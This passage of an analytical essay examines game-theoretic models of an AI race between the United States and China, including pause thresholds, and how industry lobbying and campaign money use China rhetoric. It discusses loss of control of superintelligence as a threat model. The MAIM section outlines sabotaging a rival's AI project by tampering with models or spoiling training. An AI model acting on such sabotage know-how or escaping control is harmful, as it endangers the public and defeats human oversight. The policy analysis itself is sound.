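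Both teams keep cutting safety until it reaches 0.5. At that level the winner's AI fails half the time, so winning is worth only half as much as it would be with full safety, and a further cut would lose as much as it gained. For *n* teams, safety settles at *s* = µ/(*en*), or at full safety if the formula gives more than 1. The table applies this formula to two teams with µ at 1.

| Enmity | Safety each side chooses | Chance of disaster | Payoff to each side | Payoff if both had kept full safety |
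|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.00 | 0% | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| 0.75 | 0.67 | 33% | 0.42 | 0.63 |
| 1 | 0.50 | 50% | 0.25 | 0.50 |

Safety falls as enmity rises because losing hurts more, so each side accepts more risk for the same increase in its chance of winning. The last two columns show that at full enmity each side gets half of what it would have had if both had been careful. Neither side can escape this trap alone, because a side that went back to full safety would win only one time in eight, and its payoff would fall from 0.25 to 0.125. These figures illustrate a mechanism and are not based on data about what developers spend on safety.

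Adding teams has a similar effect. With three teams at full enmity, safety drops to a third. Cutting corners leaves a team worse off only when it would have won anyway, which happens less often with more rivals.

### Why knowing more can make things worse

One might expect the race to calm down if the teams knew where they stood. Armstrong and colleagues found that it often gets more dangerous. Their formulas give these chances of disaster for two teams, again with µ at 1:

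| Enmity | Nobody knows any capability | Each side knows only its own | Both sides know both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 0.75 | 33% | 62% | 56% |
| 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |

A team that knows it is weak expects to lose the race, so it gives up little by taking risks with safety. A stronger team that suspects this must also cut some safety precautions to stay ahead.

When all competitors can see each other's capability, the leader's safety level equals the capability gap between it and the runner-up, divided by enmity, up to a maximum of 1. A wider gap therefore lets the leader be more careful. With a gap of 0.3 and full enmity, the leader chooses a safety level of only 0.3, because at any higher level the runner-up would gain by cutting its own safety and overtaking.

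If skill matters more, secrecy becomes safer than openness. With µ at 2 and full enmity, the chance of disaster is 33% when each team knows only its own capability and 42% when both teams know each other's as well. When skill matters a lot and each team knows only its own capability, adding teams can make the race safer because a weak team becomes less likely to win.

Total ignorance is always at least as safe as knowledge, but no government can choose it. Armstrong and colleagues thought in 2013 that AI research was close to total ignorance, because nobody knew how hard the problem was. In 2026 both governments can compare their countries' models on public tests, though the tests are imprecise.

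In this model the highest score always wins. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023) added luck to it in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*. They call a race decisive when a small lead in performance greatly raises the chance of winning. In their formula, a lead of 0.1 gives a 52% chance of winning if decisiveness is 1, and an 88% chance if it is 20. More decisive races are usually more dangerous, because each cut in safety raises the chance of winning by more.

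Decisiveness also determines whether openness helps. Rivals who learn that they are far apart compete less, while those who learn that they are close cut back on safety to get ahead. In a simulation with high enmity, openness was safer than secrecy when decisiveness was below 6, and secrecy was safer above that.

Emery-Xu and colleagues illustrate this with the Cold War. In 1957 the Soviet Union launched Sputnik, the first satellite, in full view of the world. The United States hurried its own delayed programme and launched a satellite four months later. During the missile race of the same period, Soviet leaders boasted about missiles they did not have. American planners could not check the boasts, assumed the United States was behind, and built missiles quickly.

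The missile case only partly fits the model. In 1961 the Americans learned that they had 40 long-range missiles to the Soviet Union's 4, yet by 1965 they had more than 1,000. Fear of being behind cannot explain that growth, which must have had other causes.

The atomic bomb shows how a race can become more decisive. In 1939 and 1940, estimates of the uranium needed for a bomb ranged from one pound to 44 tons, and scientists in rival countries were still publishing their results. By 1942, the American government could forecast when a bomb would be ready. It spent heavily on the project and later went ahead with the first test, although Edward Teller, a physicist on the project, had feared that the explosion might ignite the atmosphere.

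These findings weaken Sarah Kreps's case for a faster and more open race. Openness would help while progress depends on luck, or if one country is far ahead. It could do harm late in a close race, when both sides know which investments will succeed. This applies to openness about capabilities, not to the openness a treaty requires about whether each side is keeping its promises.

Emery-Xu and colleagues also drop the assumption that only the winner's safety matters. If the loser's system can cause a disaster too, both sides take less care, since each suffers only part of the harm from its own carelessness. This version is closer to AI, where the second-best developer also builds and releases powerful models. But Stafford, Trager and Dafoe (2022) found in *Safety Not Guaranteed* that the country behind does not always act recklessly. If hostility is moderate, or that country is not very capable,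 it leaves a risky technology unused until it has caught up.

### When racing pays

In the RAND study *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025) ask whether a country should speed up at all. In their model, two countries choose once and simultaneously between a baseline pace and an accelerated one that puts less effort into reducing risk. Exactly one country reaches AGI first and receives a payoff of *A*, while the other receives *B* from adopting the technology later.

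If both choose the same pace, each has an even chance of coming first. If only one accelerates, the slower country comes first with probability *x*, below one half. If either accelerates, both suffer a harm *c*, which covers misuse, loss of control and conflict between great powers.

A country that accelerates alone raises its chance of coming first from 0.5 to 1 − *x*. The gain is (0.5 − *x*)(*A* − *B*), and the harm is *c*. If *A* is 100, *B* is 40 and *x* is 0.3, all invented numbers, the gain is 0.2 × 60, or 12. The table shows what a country can expect if the harm is smaller or larger than 12.

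| | Harm of 8 | Harm of 20 |
|---|---|---|
| Both stay at baseline | 70 | 70 |
| It accelerates alone | 74 | 62 |
| Both accelerate | 62 | 50 |
| It stays at baseline alone | 50 | 38 |

If the harm is 8, the game is a prisoner's dilemma, and both countries end up with 62 instead of 70. If the harm is 20, it is a trust dilemma, which Abraham and colleagues call a coordination game, and mutual restraint can last. Katzke and Futerman go further, as does *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026), with models in which holding back can be in a country's own interest.

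The RAND model assumes that the full harm occurs as soon as one country accelerates. Restraint by the other then prevents nothing, so a country always does best to accelerate if its rival does, however large the harm. Supporters of racing make the same assumption when they say that China would build the dangerous systems anyway. Abraham and colleagues list this assumption among their simplifications. If the second country to accelerate caused more than 12 further units of harm, it would do better to hold back even if its rival raced.

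### Timelines and interim returns

AI companies earn money long before anyone builds AGI, and governments can change course along the way. Abraham and colleagues therefore made a second version of their game that runs in rounds. In each round, AGI fails to arrive with probability *p*, and both countries collect interim returns from ordinary AI. The game ends once AGI arrives.

In this example, the harm is still 8. Each country earns 3 a round if both stay at baseline and 1 if both accelerate, because an all-out race is expensive. A country that accelerates alone earns 4. If each country must choose one pace for the whole game, restraint fails however long AGI takes to arrive, because accelerating alone brings a higher payoff both before AGI arrives and when it does.

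Restraint is more likely if the countries can respond to each other's choices. Suppose they agree to stay at baseline, and that both will accelerate permanently if either breaks the agreement. If AGI has a 10% chance of arriving in each round, keeping the agreement is worth 97 to a country and breaking it is worth about 75. If the chance is 80%, keeping it is worth about 71 and breaking it about 72, so the agreement collapses.

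Leaders who expect AGI soon may feel the most need for restraint, but they will find it harder to agree on it, because little time would remain to punish a state that cheated.

The threat of punishment also works only if each country can see what the other is doing. *Racing to Ruin* (2026) models AI companies that would stop if and only if their rivals stopped. When they can't observe each other well, they enter a war of attrition, in which each waits for the others to stop first.

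Root (2026) is less hopeful about repeated play in another RAND paper, *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*. Root first models a single choice in which the United States and China would grow fastest by cooperating but end up sabotaging each other. Root then adds repeated play, AGI-related "wonder weapons" and the possibility of a pre-emptive strike, and each addition makes the competition worse. Cooperation becomes possible only when Root includes dangers that build up for both countries, such as misuse and loss of control. In both RAND papers, cooperation therefore depends on leaders taking the shared dangers seriously.

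### How much a rival's progress hurts

A trap also requires that each country's progress harm the other. In a simple model, a country values its own capability minus its rival's capability multiplied by a weight. At a weight of 0 it ignores its rival, and at a weight of 1 it cares only about the difference between them.

Suppose that racing gains a country 10 units of capability but loses it the equivalent of 4 through spending and accidents. Racing then leaves it 6 units better off than not racing, whatever its rival does and whatever weight it gives to its rival's progress. If both countries race, however, each also loses 10 units times that weight because of the other's progress. With a weight of 0.2, each loses 2 and ends up 4 better off than if neither had raced, so the race is ordinary, useful competition. With a weight of 0.9, each loses 9 and ends up 3 worse off than if neither had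 raced. In this example the race is a trap only if the weight is above 0.6.

The weight probably differs from one use of AI to another. A Chinese model that finds a new medicine does Americans little harm and may do them good, while one that guides missiles is a direct threat. Since the same models are increasingly used for both, each government has to settle on one overall view. Talk in Washington of total defeat implies a weight close to 1.

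### What the models leave out

The models of countries described here all treat each country as a single decision-maker. In the United States, five companies decide how fast to develop AI, and they compete with each other as well as with China. In the model by Armstrong and colleagues, when no team knows its own or any other team's capability, two teams with an enmity of 0.5 are perfectly safe, but six teams with the same enmity choose a safety level of only a third. Part of the trap may therefore come from competition between companies, and Washington could ease that part without Beijing's help, because one federal rule can bind every American developer.

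The models in which countries choose only once also make restraint look riskier than it usually is. Jervis points out that a state able to survive being cheated doesn't have to guess what its rival will do, because it can wait and respond. Developers release new AI models every few months, so the United States could try a small slowdown and reverse it if China did not follow. This argument works if progress is gradual, but not if a few months' lead could become permanent.

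Abraham and colleagues also assume that both governments agree on the size of the harm. If Washington instead puts it at 8 and Beijing at 20, with the other numbers unchanged, Washington accelerates whatever Beijing does, and Beijing accelerates in response, though it would have preferred mutual restraint. One government that takes the danger lightly is therefore enough to start a race. Abraham and colleagues also cite evidence that the two governments may have different goals, with the United States caring more about building the most advanced models and China more about putting AI to wide use.

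None of the models includes voters. Emery-Xu and colleagues come closest by assuming that democracies care more than autocracies about avoiding a disaster. This makes a democracy more careful, but less so when its rival is an autocracy than when its rival is another democracy. Abraham and colleagues mention that small accidents might cause a public backlash that slows the country that was rushing, but they leave this out of their calculations.

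Adding voters to the RAND model could change its result a good deal. The model's harm falls on both countries if either accelerates, so a government cannot escape it by holding back alone. Voters, however, would punish only a government that accelerates, so it could avoid this penalty by holding back. If the harm is 8, an electoral penalty above 4 would make accelerating alone worse than mutual restraint, turning the prisoner's dilemma into a trust dilemma. A penalty above 12 would make holding back the better choice for the United States even if China raced.

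Domestic politics can also push a government towards racing. Jervis notes that cooperation becomes especially hard when a military-industrial complex makes arms attractive for their own sake, and easier when pressing needs at home make them costly. Companies that profit from speed could likewise reward a government for accelerating and cancel out the voters' displeasure. The models show that two sensible governments could end up in a race that neither wants, but they leave out the people at home who gain or lose from the American government's choice, so they do not show that it is racing against its will.

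## The view that racing defeats its own purpose

Several philosophers and AI researchers doubt that racing is a government's best choice for itself given what its rival may do, as it would be in a prisoner's dilemma. They argue that a selfish state which took superintelligence seriously would rather have both sides hold back than race alone. Grace (2026) writes in *AI as a Trojan horse race* that going fast "is not clearly good, even selfishly". If they are right, Washington has misjudged its own interests rather than been forced to race by its rival, and voters who want AI to slow down may have judged the national interest better than their government.

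### Taking the racers at their word

Katzke and Futerman grant supporters of racing that superintelligence would give the first state to build it a decisive military advantage, and that states are rational, well informed and concerned above all with survival. They conclude that the winner would still face a possible war with its rival, a machine it might not control, and a dangerous concentration of power at home.

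The danger of war comes from the size of the prize. Aschenbrenner himself expects strong incentives to strike before a rival's lead becomes permanent. Katzke and Futerman add that Beijing might attack only data centres or chip factories and gamble that the war would stay limited. They see only three ways for the United States to avoid this risk, and none of them helps the case for racing:

- Beijing might not understand what superintelligence means, but then Washington has nobody to race against.
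- Washington might keep the project secret, but its power use, construction and supply chains would give it away.
- Beijing might expect to win, but then the race is so close that the United States has no lead to spend on safety.

Rendall and colleagues are less sure that Beijing would attack. Politicians may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction until it exists, and it is hard to imagine a nuclear power going to war over a rival's apparently harmless computing. But they note that the United States risked nuclear war over the Soviet missiles in Cuba. The danger of war also depends on the claim, which Fearon disputes, that superintelligence could disarm a nuclear state. If Fearon is right, China has less reason to attack, but the United States also has less to gain by winning the race.

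Katzke and Futerman argue that loss of control is both more likely and worse if the assumption of decisive advantage is true, though they do not estimate how likely it is. A system that could defeat every army and every other AI would probably have improved extremely fast, leaving little time to adapt the methods used to control earlier systems. If it escaped control, its makers would face the weapon they had meant for their enemies.

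The third danger, which bears most directly on voters, is that a government racing to protect democracy from Beijing could end democracy at home if it won. Whoever controlled such a system, whether a company, a project leader or a security agency, would have the same advantage over other Americans that the United States would have over China, making a coup much easier. A race would also make the project fast and secret, so the public would have no say in how it was run.

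This reasoning is strongest against people who expect a decisive weapon, such as Aschenbrenner. It is much weaker against the White House's *America's AI Action Plan*, which is mostly about building the largest AI industry. Katzke and Futerman accept this limit, saying that the United States can pursue a general technological advantage without racing to superintelligence.

Aschenbrenner's answer to the danger of losing control is that a large lead would let the United States pause later. Rendall and colleagues reply that this plan works only if China waits while Washington builds superintelligence, and then either accepts American terms or loses a war whose toll Americans would tolerate. The plan also requires a government that wants to use its lead for safety. They see little sign of one, and point to the drive in early 2025 to dismiss all recently hired federal staff, who included most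 of those working on AI. That judgement is a little harsh by late 2026, since Trump's June order provides for testing new models, though stopping work on a model while a rival catches up would be a much larger step than testing it.

### Why haste hurts safety research

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) argue in *Against racing to AGI* that racing gives researchers less time to study each generation of models. If a race doubles the speed of development, each generation is the newest for half as long, so researchers have half the time to study it before a more dangerous one replaces it. Supporters of racing sometimes argue instead that speed reduces safety only slightly, because researchers learn most about controlling advanced AI by studying advanced AI.

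They add that much safety research consists of finding out whether a model is dangerous, which is useful only if the developer can then stop. They borrow the philosopher Joe Carlsmith's idea that a developer is safe as long as the models it builds stay within the range it knows how to handle. Tests can show that the next model will fall outside that range, but a developer that would lose too much by waiting will build it anyway.

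Even an obedient AI would leave some dangers in place. Its owner could misuse it, a frightened rival could still start a war, and people could gradually hand decisions to machines until nobody was in charge. Preventing these things takes laws, treaties and public debate, which faster chips do not speed up.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum then revise the racers' payoffs step by step. The numbers are illustrative, and only their order matters.

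| | Both hold back | One races alone | Both race | One holds back alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The racers' view | 3 | 4 | 2 | 0 |
| Adding the dangers of a race | 3 | 4 | 1 | 0 |
| Doubting that the winner takes everything | 3 | 3 | 1 | 0 |
| Adding the benefits of cooperation | 5 | 3 | 1 | 0 |

The first two rows are prisoner's dilemmas and the last is a trust dilemma. The third row supports the case against racing less than Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum suggest. They say racing no longer dominates there, but a country still loses nothing by racing if its rival holds back, and gains if its rival races. Their argument therefore depends entirely on the last step, the benefits of cooperation, which are the hardest part to guarantee. They could have argued more directly, because a country that races alone can also lose control of what it builds. Lowering the entry in the second column to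 2 for that reason would make the game a trust dilemma even without the benefits of cooperation.

They take no position on what a country should do if its rival is certain to race. They think no rival is certain to do so, and that a country that races makes its rival more likely to race too.

### A bid for dominance invites sabotage

In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang reach a similar conclusion without relying on trust. They expect any state that tries to monopolise superintelligence to provoke its rivals into sabotaging the attempt. They call this mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM), after the mutual assured destruction of the nuclear age.

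A rival would start by spying on the project. It could then bribe insiders to tamper with a model, or have hackers quietly spoil its training. If that failed, it could openly attack a data centre's cooling or power supply and, as a last resort, fire missiles at it. Hendrycks and colleagues think defence is close to hopeless. Burying a giant data centre could take three to five times as long as building an ordinary one and raise the project's cost to several hundred billion dollars, and even then staff could betray the project.

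Unlike appeals to the shared danger, MAIM can restrain a government that does not fear losing control. Hendrycks and colleagues suspect that many leaders would not fear it enough. During the Manhattan Project, the physicist Arthur Compton thought that a chance of igniting the atmosphere above three in a million would be too high. In a close race for superintelligence, they warn, officials might accept a risk of ten per cent or more rather than fall behind. They also dismiss a voluntary moratorium, because armed forces want the same hacking and autonomous abilities that are meant to trigger it, and nobody could check that the other side had stopped.

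To keep the threat from starting a war, they want governments to say in advance what they would attack and in what order, build data centres far from cities, and let rivals inspect enough to tell a dangerous project from a chatbot service.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum find deterrence worth studying but cannot say whether it would make the world safer. Hackers can disrupt a data centre, but smaller ones will be enough as algorithms and chips improve, so deterrence would at most delay AI development. If AI made computer networks very hard to break into, missiles would be the only threat left. Both governments would also have to believe the threat beforehand, and one could attack a building because it was wrong about what was inside.

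The claim that MAIM already describes relations between the two powers is doubtful. American and Chinese developers have kept building stronger models since the strategy appeared in March 2025, and fear of sabotage has not visibly slowed them. Hendrycks and colleagues could reply that nobody has yet made an open bid for monopoly.

### A model in which pausing can pay

*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, by Edward Roussel and six co-authors, models how bad a loss of control would have to be before a selfish state preferred to pause. The paper is not independent support for the works above. Leonard Dung is an author of this paper and two of those works, and two of Roussel's co-authors belong to the Future of Life Institute, which wants a ban on superintelligence until scientists agree that it is safe. But its model is explicit enough for anyone to check.

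Two countries each choose once, either to race or to pause. A pause means halting for long enough to make the work as safe as possible, and either country may still reach superintelligence first afterwards. Five quantities determine the result:

- **The capability gap, Δ,** is 0 when the two are equal.
- **The winner's advantage, *W*,** sets what defeat is worth. A country gets 1 if it wins safely and 1 − *W* if its rival does.
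- **The cost of lost control, *C*,** falls on both countries, whoever caused the disaster. Each then gets −*C*.
- **Uncertainty, σ,** covers doubt about whether and how anyone can build superintelligence. In the formulas it works like luck: when σ is close to 0, the more capable country almost always wins.
- **The safety level, *s*,** is 1 for a country that pauses and 0.85 for one that races, which leaves a 15% risk of disaster if that country wins.

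If both make the same choice, the leader wins with probability 1/(1 + e^(−Δ/σ)). Racing against a paused rival counts as an extra 0.15 of capability, the amount of safety given up. With *r* as the rival's safety level, a country can expect

chance of winning × [*s* − (1 − *s*)*C*] + chance of losing × [*r*(1 − *W*) − (1 − *r*)*C*].

In this example, two equal countries have *W* at 1 and σ at 0.1. If both pause, each has an even chance of a safe victory, which gives it an expected value of 0.5. A country that races alone raises its chance of winning from 50% to 82%, but 15% of its victories end in disaster. The table shows what a country can expect at three values of *C*.

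| | *C* = 1 | *C* = 4 | *C* = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both pause | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| It races alone | 0.57 | 0.20 | −0.53 |
| Both race | 0.28 | −0.18 | −1.08 |
| It pauses alone | 0.06 | −0.31 | −1.04 |

If the cost is 1, a country does better by racing whatever its rival does. At 4, it prefers to match its rival, and at 10, it prefers to pause even if its rival races.

The first change comes when *C* reaches about 1.6, and a mutual pause between equals becomes stable. Because *W* is 1, a safe defeat is worth 0, so *C* measures how much worse a disaster is than defeat. The pause is therefore stable once the drop from defeat to disaster is about 1.6 times the drop from victory to defeat. Anyone who thinks the disaster could be human extinction can easily accept a ratio that high.

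Pausing while a rival races is worthwhile only above a threshold of about 8.9. The country that pauses cuts its own chance of winning from 50% to 18%, but the chance of disaster falls only from 15% to about 12%, because the reckless rival now usually wins. Supporters of racing are right that stopping alone does little to reduce the risk of disaster.

### Four thresholds and four worlds

Each country has one threshold for joining a pause and another for pausing while its rival races, which makes four in all. When the countries are equal, their thresholds are the same. The formulas of Roussel and colleagues give these values of *C*:

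| | Joins a pause above | Pauses against a racer above |
|---|---|---|
| Equal countries, *W* = 1, σ = 0.1 | 1.6 | 8.9 |
| Equal countries, *W* = 0.7, σ = 0.1 | 0.8 | 5.9 |
| Equal countries, *W* = 1, σ = 0.2 | 0.8 | 2.2 |
| Leader by 0.1, *W* = 1, σ = 0.1 | 0.4 | 4.3 |
| The country 0.1 behind, *W* = 1, σ = 0.1 | 2.8 | 13.4 |

If the loser keeps 30% of the prize, a disaster has to be only about half as bad for a mutual pause to hold. More uncertainty has a similar effect, because extra speed adds less to a country's chance of winning when luck matters more. A lead makes a mutual pause harder to sustain, because both countries must agree to it. The leader joins readily because it will probably win anyway, but the country behind would give up its best hope of catching up. A lead of 0.1 therefore raises the severity of disaster needed for a stable mutual pause from 1.6 to 2.8.

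Roussel and colleagues sort the outcomes into four "worlds". In Preemption, both countries race, even if they expect it to end badly. In Trust, a mutual pause and a mutual race are both stable, as in any trust dilemma. In Safe Harmony, only a mutual pause is stable. With *W* at 1 and σ at 0.1, two equal countries are in Preemption below 1.6, in Trust from 1.6 to 8.9, and in Safe Harmony above 8.9. If one country has a lead of 0.1, Safe Harmony begins at 4.3, because the leader will then pause whatever the other country does, and the other country prefers to pause too.

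The remaining world, Subversion, requires a larger lead. Suppose the lead is 0.2 and *C* is 2. The leader pauses, because racing would add little to its already good chances. The country behind then races, since this raises its chance of winning from 12% to 38%. The leader still does better by pausing, even though it knows the other country will race.

### A simpler version and its main critic

*The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, an essay from August 2026, relies on fewer assumptions. If nobody builds superintelligence, nothing changes. If somebody does, either the builder wins as much as the rival loses, or the builder loses control and both face doom. A mutual pause is stable once the risk of doom exceeds *V*/(*V* + *D*), where *V* is how good victory would be and *D* is how bad doom would be. This threshold is 50% if the two are equally large and 10% if doom is nine times as bad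 as victory is good.

The essay answers Hunter Ash, a commentator who argues that nuclear deterrence has no equivalent in AI. A country can own nuclear weapons without using them, but with a superintelligence that might escape control, "making it and 'firing' it are the same action". A country that had held back could not build its own superintelligence in time to retaliate. Ash concludes that restraint makes sense only for people who put the risk of doom well above 50%.

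The formula shows why that figure is too high for anyone who thinks doom is much worse than victory is good. But Ash's point about being left defenceless still holds. The essay assumes, as Abraham and colleagues do, that a second racer adds no risk. Under that assumption, a country whose rival is racing does better to race too, unless doom is certain. The essay shows that two countries could keep an agreement, but gives neither a reason to stop first.

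### The weak points

The results of these models depend mainly on how bad leaders think losing control would be. Treasury Secretary Bessent says that nothing else would matter if China pulled away. This in effect sets *C* at zero, because it implies that no disaster could be worse than defeat. When *C* is zero and *W* is 1, two equal countries race.

Roussel and colleagues reply that leaders are coming to see the harm as greater. They cite the 2023 open letter with more than 30,000 signatures, the extinction warning that the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and DeepMind signed two months later, Biden's executive order, the Bletchley Declaration and the new government institutes for AI safety. Nearly all of these government actions date from 2023 and 2024, and Trump has since revoked Biden's order and dismissed such warnings. The evidence shows growing alarm among researchers, but not that the people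 now running the American government share it.

The 15% risk is also open to challenge. Roussel and colleagues chose the figure themselves after noting that the median estimate for human extinction is often about 5%, that between 38% and 51% of researchers in a large survey saw at least a 10% chance of some very bad outcome, and that an older survey put the chance of a bad or extremely bad result at 31%. If the risk were 5% and racing brought the same gain in speed, a mutual pause between equals would become stable only at a *C* of 6.8. In their own formula, a smaller risk also brings a smaller gain in speed, which lowers that threshold to 2.9.

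The broader estimates also cover disasters less severe than extinction, so someone who uses the 15% figure should not combine it with the harm of everyone dying. The model also favors restraint because its pause removes all the risk, which no real pause could guarantee.

Even in a trust dilemma, a government should pause only if it is confident enough that its rival will too. In the model of two equal countries, with *W* at 1 and σ at 0.1, a government that sets *C* at 2 needs to think its rival is at least 79% likely to pause. If it sets *C* at 4, 31% is enough. Katzke and Futerman make the same point with payoffs of 10 for mutual restraint, 2 for racing alone, 1 for a mutual race and 0 for holding back alone, where a government needs to be only 11% sure of its rival's restraint. They infer that far from perfect inspections could still support an agreement, and that political will is the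 greater obstacle.

They also show how a sensible government might still race. Suppose Washington sees a 10% chance of losing control if it builds superintelligence, and a 20% chance that China will build it if the United States does not. If Washington considers a Chinese success at least as bad as losing control, it will go ahead. It would change its mind if it put the chance of China building superintelligence below 10%, so its decision can depend more on its beliefs about Beijing than on its beliefs about AI.

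Rendall and colleagues suggest that a country that found a way to keep superintelligence under control could share it with its rivals without having to trust them. During the Cold War, the United States told the Soviet Union about locks that prevent the unauthorised use of nuclear weapons, because an accidental Soviet launch would have killed Americans. A country that knew how to control superintelligence would have the same selfish reason to share its method.

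These arguments are all about what is good for a country. Roussel and colleagues concede that an American governing party is also trying to keep power in an election every four years. A policy that is bad for the country may still help the party win.

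## The view that talk of a race serves domestic interests

Like a governing party, chip designers, AI companies, defence contractors and their investors can gain when Washington treats AI as a race it must win. Some researchers think the race exists partly because these groups keep describing it as one. If so, voters who want AI development to slow down face opposition from people whose income depends on it moving quickly.

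Concern about talk of an AI race predates ChatGPT. In *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage*, Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2018) distinguished the dangers of an actual race from the dangers of talking as if there were one. They warned of corner-cutting on safety and a higher risk of conflict. They also accepted that the talk reflected real changes, including China's announcement that it aimed for global leadership in AI. Their short paper did not test whether such talk had changed anyone's behaviour.

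### Who tells the story

In *The Most Dangerous Fiction* (2025), Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who studies AI risk at Cambridge, compares American claims about China with China's own statements and spending. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum quote its finding that neither Chinese rhetoric nor public evidence on investment supports the view that China is racing to AGI. A passage reproduced in *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) calls the race a fiction because a race "needs at least two competitors trying to win". In The Wire China, Ó hÉigeartaigh and Kristy Loke argue that the real race is between American companies, which use the prospect of Chinese AGI to justify it.

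This is good evidence that American claims went beyond what anyone could show, but the speakers may not have known this, and a secret Chinese programme might leave few public traces.

*When the Chips Are Down* (2026), by Ó hÉigeartaigh and three co-authors, looks at the Americans who talk of a race. One co-author presents much of its evidence in *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, published in Transformer, which records who cited China, what they wanted and what they got. According to the New Yorker, Sam Altman of OpenAI warned American spy agencies in 2017 of a Chinese "AGI Manhattan Project" and said that OpenAI would need billions in public money to match it. One official later concluded that this was a sales pitch. In 2018 Mark Zuckerberg told senators, who were questioning him after a scandal over Facebook users' data, that restricting facial recognition could leave America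 behind its Chinese competitors.

Defence suppliers made the same case for a larger military AI budget. Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI, told a House subcommittee that China was spending three times as much on AI as the United States. Scale AI won a $249 million defence deal in 2022, and the software company Palantir won contracts worth up to $10 billion.

Some people making the argument have since moved into government or were already close to it. Jacob Helberg, a commissioner behind the 2024 call for a Manhattan Project, advised Palantir's chief executive and became an under secretary of state. Sriram Krishnan, a White House adviser on AI, had been a partner at the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz.

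The record shows motive and access, but it does not show that the China argument led to the contracts or the appointments. The Pentagon had its own reasons to buy AI, and an administration friendly to investors might have hired them anyway. Critics of race talk also have a funder with a stake in the debate. Transformer discloses that its main funder, Coefficient Giving, supported two of the think tanks that shaped President Biden's export controls.

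People who talk of a race do not always want an all-out one. Wang bought a full-page newspaper advertisement in January 2025 telling Trump that America "must win the AI war". Less than two months later he co-wrote *Superintelligence Strategy*, which warns that a bid to monopolise superintelligence would invite sabotage.

### How a safety rule becomes a surrender

Abiri focuses on how companies and officials use the race to argue against regulation. Most of the American evidence comes from speeches, congressional hearings and the comments that companies sent the White House in March 2025, when it was preparing its AI Action Plan.

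In its comments, OpenAI warned of a Chinese Communist Party "determined to overtake us by 2030" and said that state AI laws could weaken the economy and "undermine" national security. A legislator who proposes a safety test now has to answer a charge of helping Beijing, whatever its cost or the harm it would prevent. By Transformer's count, the document mentions China more than 30 times, including in every policy proposal, even one to loosen copyright limits on training data.

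Other companies cite the same rival for different purposes, as the examples collected by Abiri and Transformer show.

| Company | What it used competition with China to support | What it stood to gain |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Faster data centre construction, more government use of AI, looser copyright rules | Lower costs and a large customer |
| Google | Federal preemption of state laws on frontier models | One set of rules instead of many |
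| Anthropic | Tighter export controls on chips | Weaker Chinese competitors |
| Nvidia | Looser export controls on chips | Sales to China |
| Palantir and Scale AI | More military spending on AI | Defence contracts |

Anthropic and Nvidia both argue that the United States must beat China, but they draw opposite conclusions about chips, and each conclusion suits the company that draws it. Either company may be sincere. But the shared premise evidently does not settle what to do, so a company can use it to support nearly any request.

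Lobbyists also aim the argument at the public. In 2024 Andreessen Horowitz paid for a website telling Californians that SB 1047, a bill requiring safety tests for powerful models, would "let China take the lead on AI". The American Edge Project, an advocacy group funded by Meta, ran similar advertisements in 2025. According to Semafor's *China becomes a scapegoat for US data center backlash*, the group's chief executive has since blamed Beijing for American opposition to data centres, saying that China is trying "to talk us into handcuffing ourselves". Experts told Semafor that the idea was far-fetched, because Chinese state media mostly repeat disputes already under way in the United States.

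Samm Sacks, who studies Chinese technology policy, told Transformer it is an "open secret" in Washington that anyone can get something done by attaching the word China to it. That is an exaggeration, since the Senate dropped the proposed ban on state AI laws even though the ban's supporters had relied heavily on arguments about China.

### What Beijing hears

In the theory's last step, China takes talk of a race as a threat and responds, which makes the fictional race real. Sacks was at an AI conference in Shanghai in July 2025 when the White House published the Action Plan. A Chinese participant there said that the plan's opening line, about a race for global dominance, made things very hard for people in China who were arguing for safety guardrails.

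One remark at a conference is weak evidence for such a large claim. Abiri also cites China's ambassador to the United Nations, who complained in 2023 of "a certain developed country" seeking technological hegemony. That same month, Beijing issued rules for generative AI that dropped the blanket licensing requirement in an earlier draft but kept security assessments and strict controls on content. Abiri reads this as another case of sacrificing regulation to competition, but a government that wanted economic growth might have done the same without a rival.

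Chinese leaders also used such language before most of the American examples, so American companies may have amplified the rivalry but did not invent it. In October 2018 Xi Jinping told the Politburo that China must occupy "the high ground" in core AI technologies.

### Campaign money in 2026

The industry backed its arguments with money in the 2026 congressional elections. Most of it went through super PACs, political committees that may spend unlimited amounts if they do not coordinate with a candidate. AI super PACs spent $79 million across 68 House and Senate seats, according to a tally reported by Stan (2026) in *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*.

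The largest network, Leading the Future, began in August 2025 with about $100 million. It favors light regulation and a single national rulebook, and promised to oppose policies that "enable China to gain global AI superiority". The investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz gave $25 million each. Each had given half that by January 2026, when Bloomberg Government's *Andreessen, Horowitz Fuel AI Industry’s $51 Million Midterm Haul* (2026) reported on the filings. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, was also among the biggest donors.

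A rival network, Public First, wants stronger safeguards. In February 2026, Anthropic gave $20 million to a nonprofit linked to the network (WYSU, 2026). Sledge (2026), in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms*, notes that Anthropic barred its gifts from being spent on elections, while its chief executive, Dario Amodei, personally gave the network $1 million. For a time, groups favouring safety rules spent more than those favouring lighter regulation. Fortune (2026) put the totals in late June at nearly $28 million and $22 million respectively.

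The two networks fought hardest over Alex Bores, a New York legislator who had co-written the state's AI safety law and was running for Congress. In Stan's account, Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million opposing Bores, and Public First spent about $15 million supporting him. Sledge puts the combined total slightly lower, at $21.3 million. Bores lost the June primary to Micah Lasher, who had also campaigned on AI safety, so neither side could show that voters had endorsed its position.

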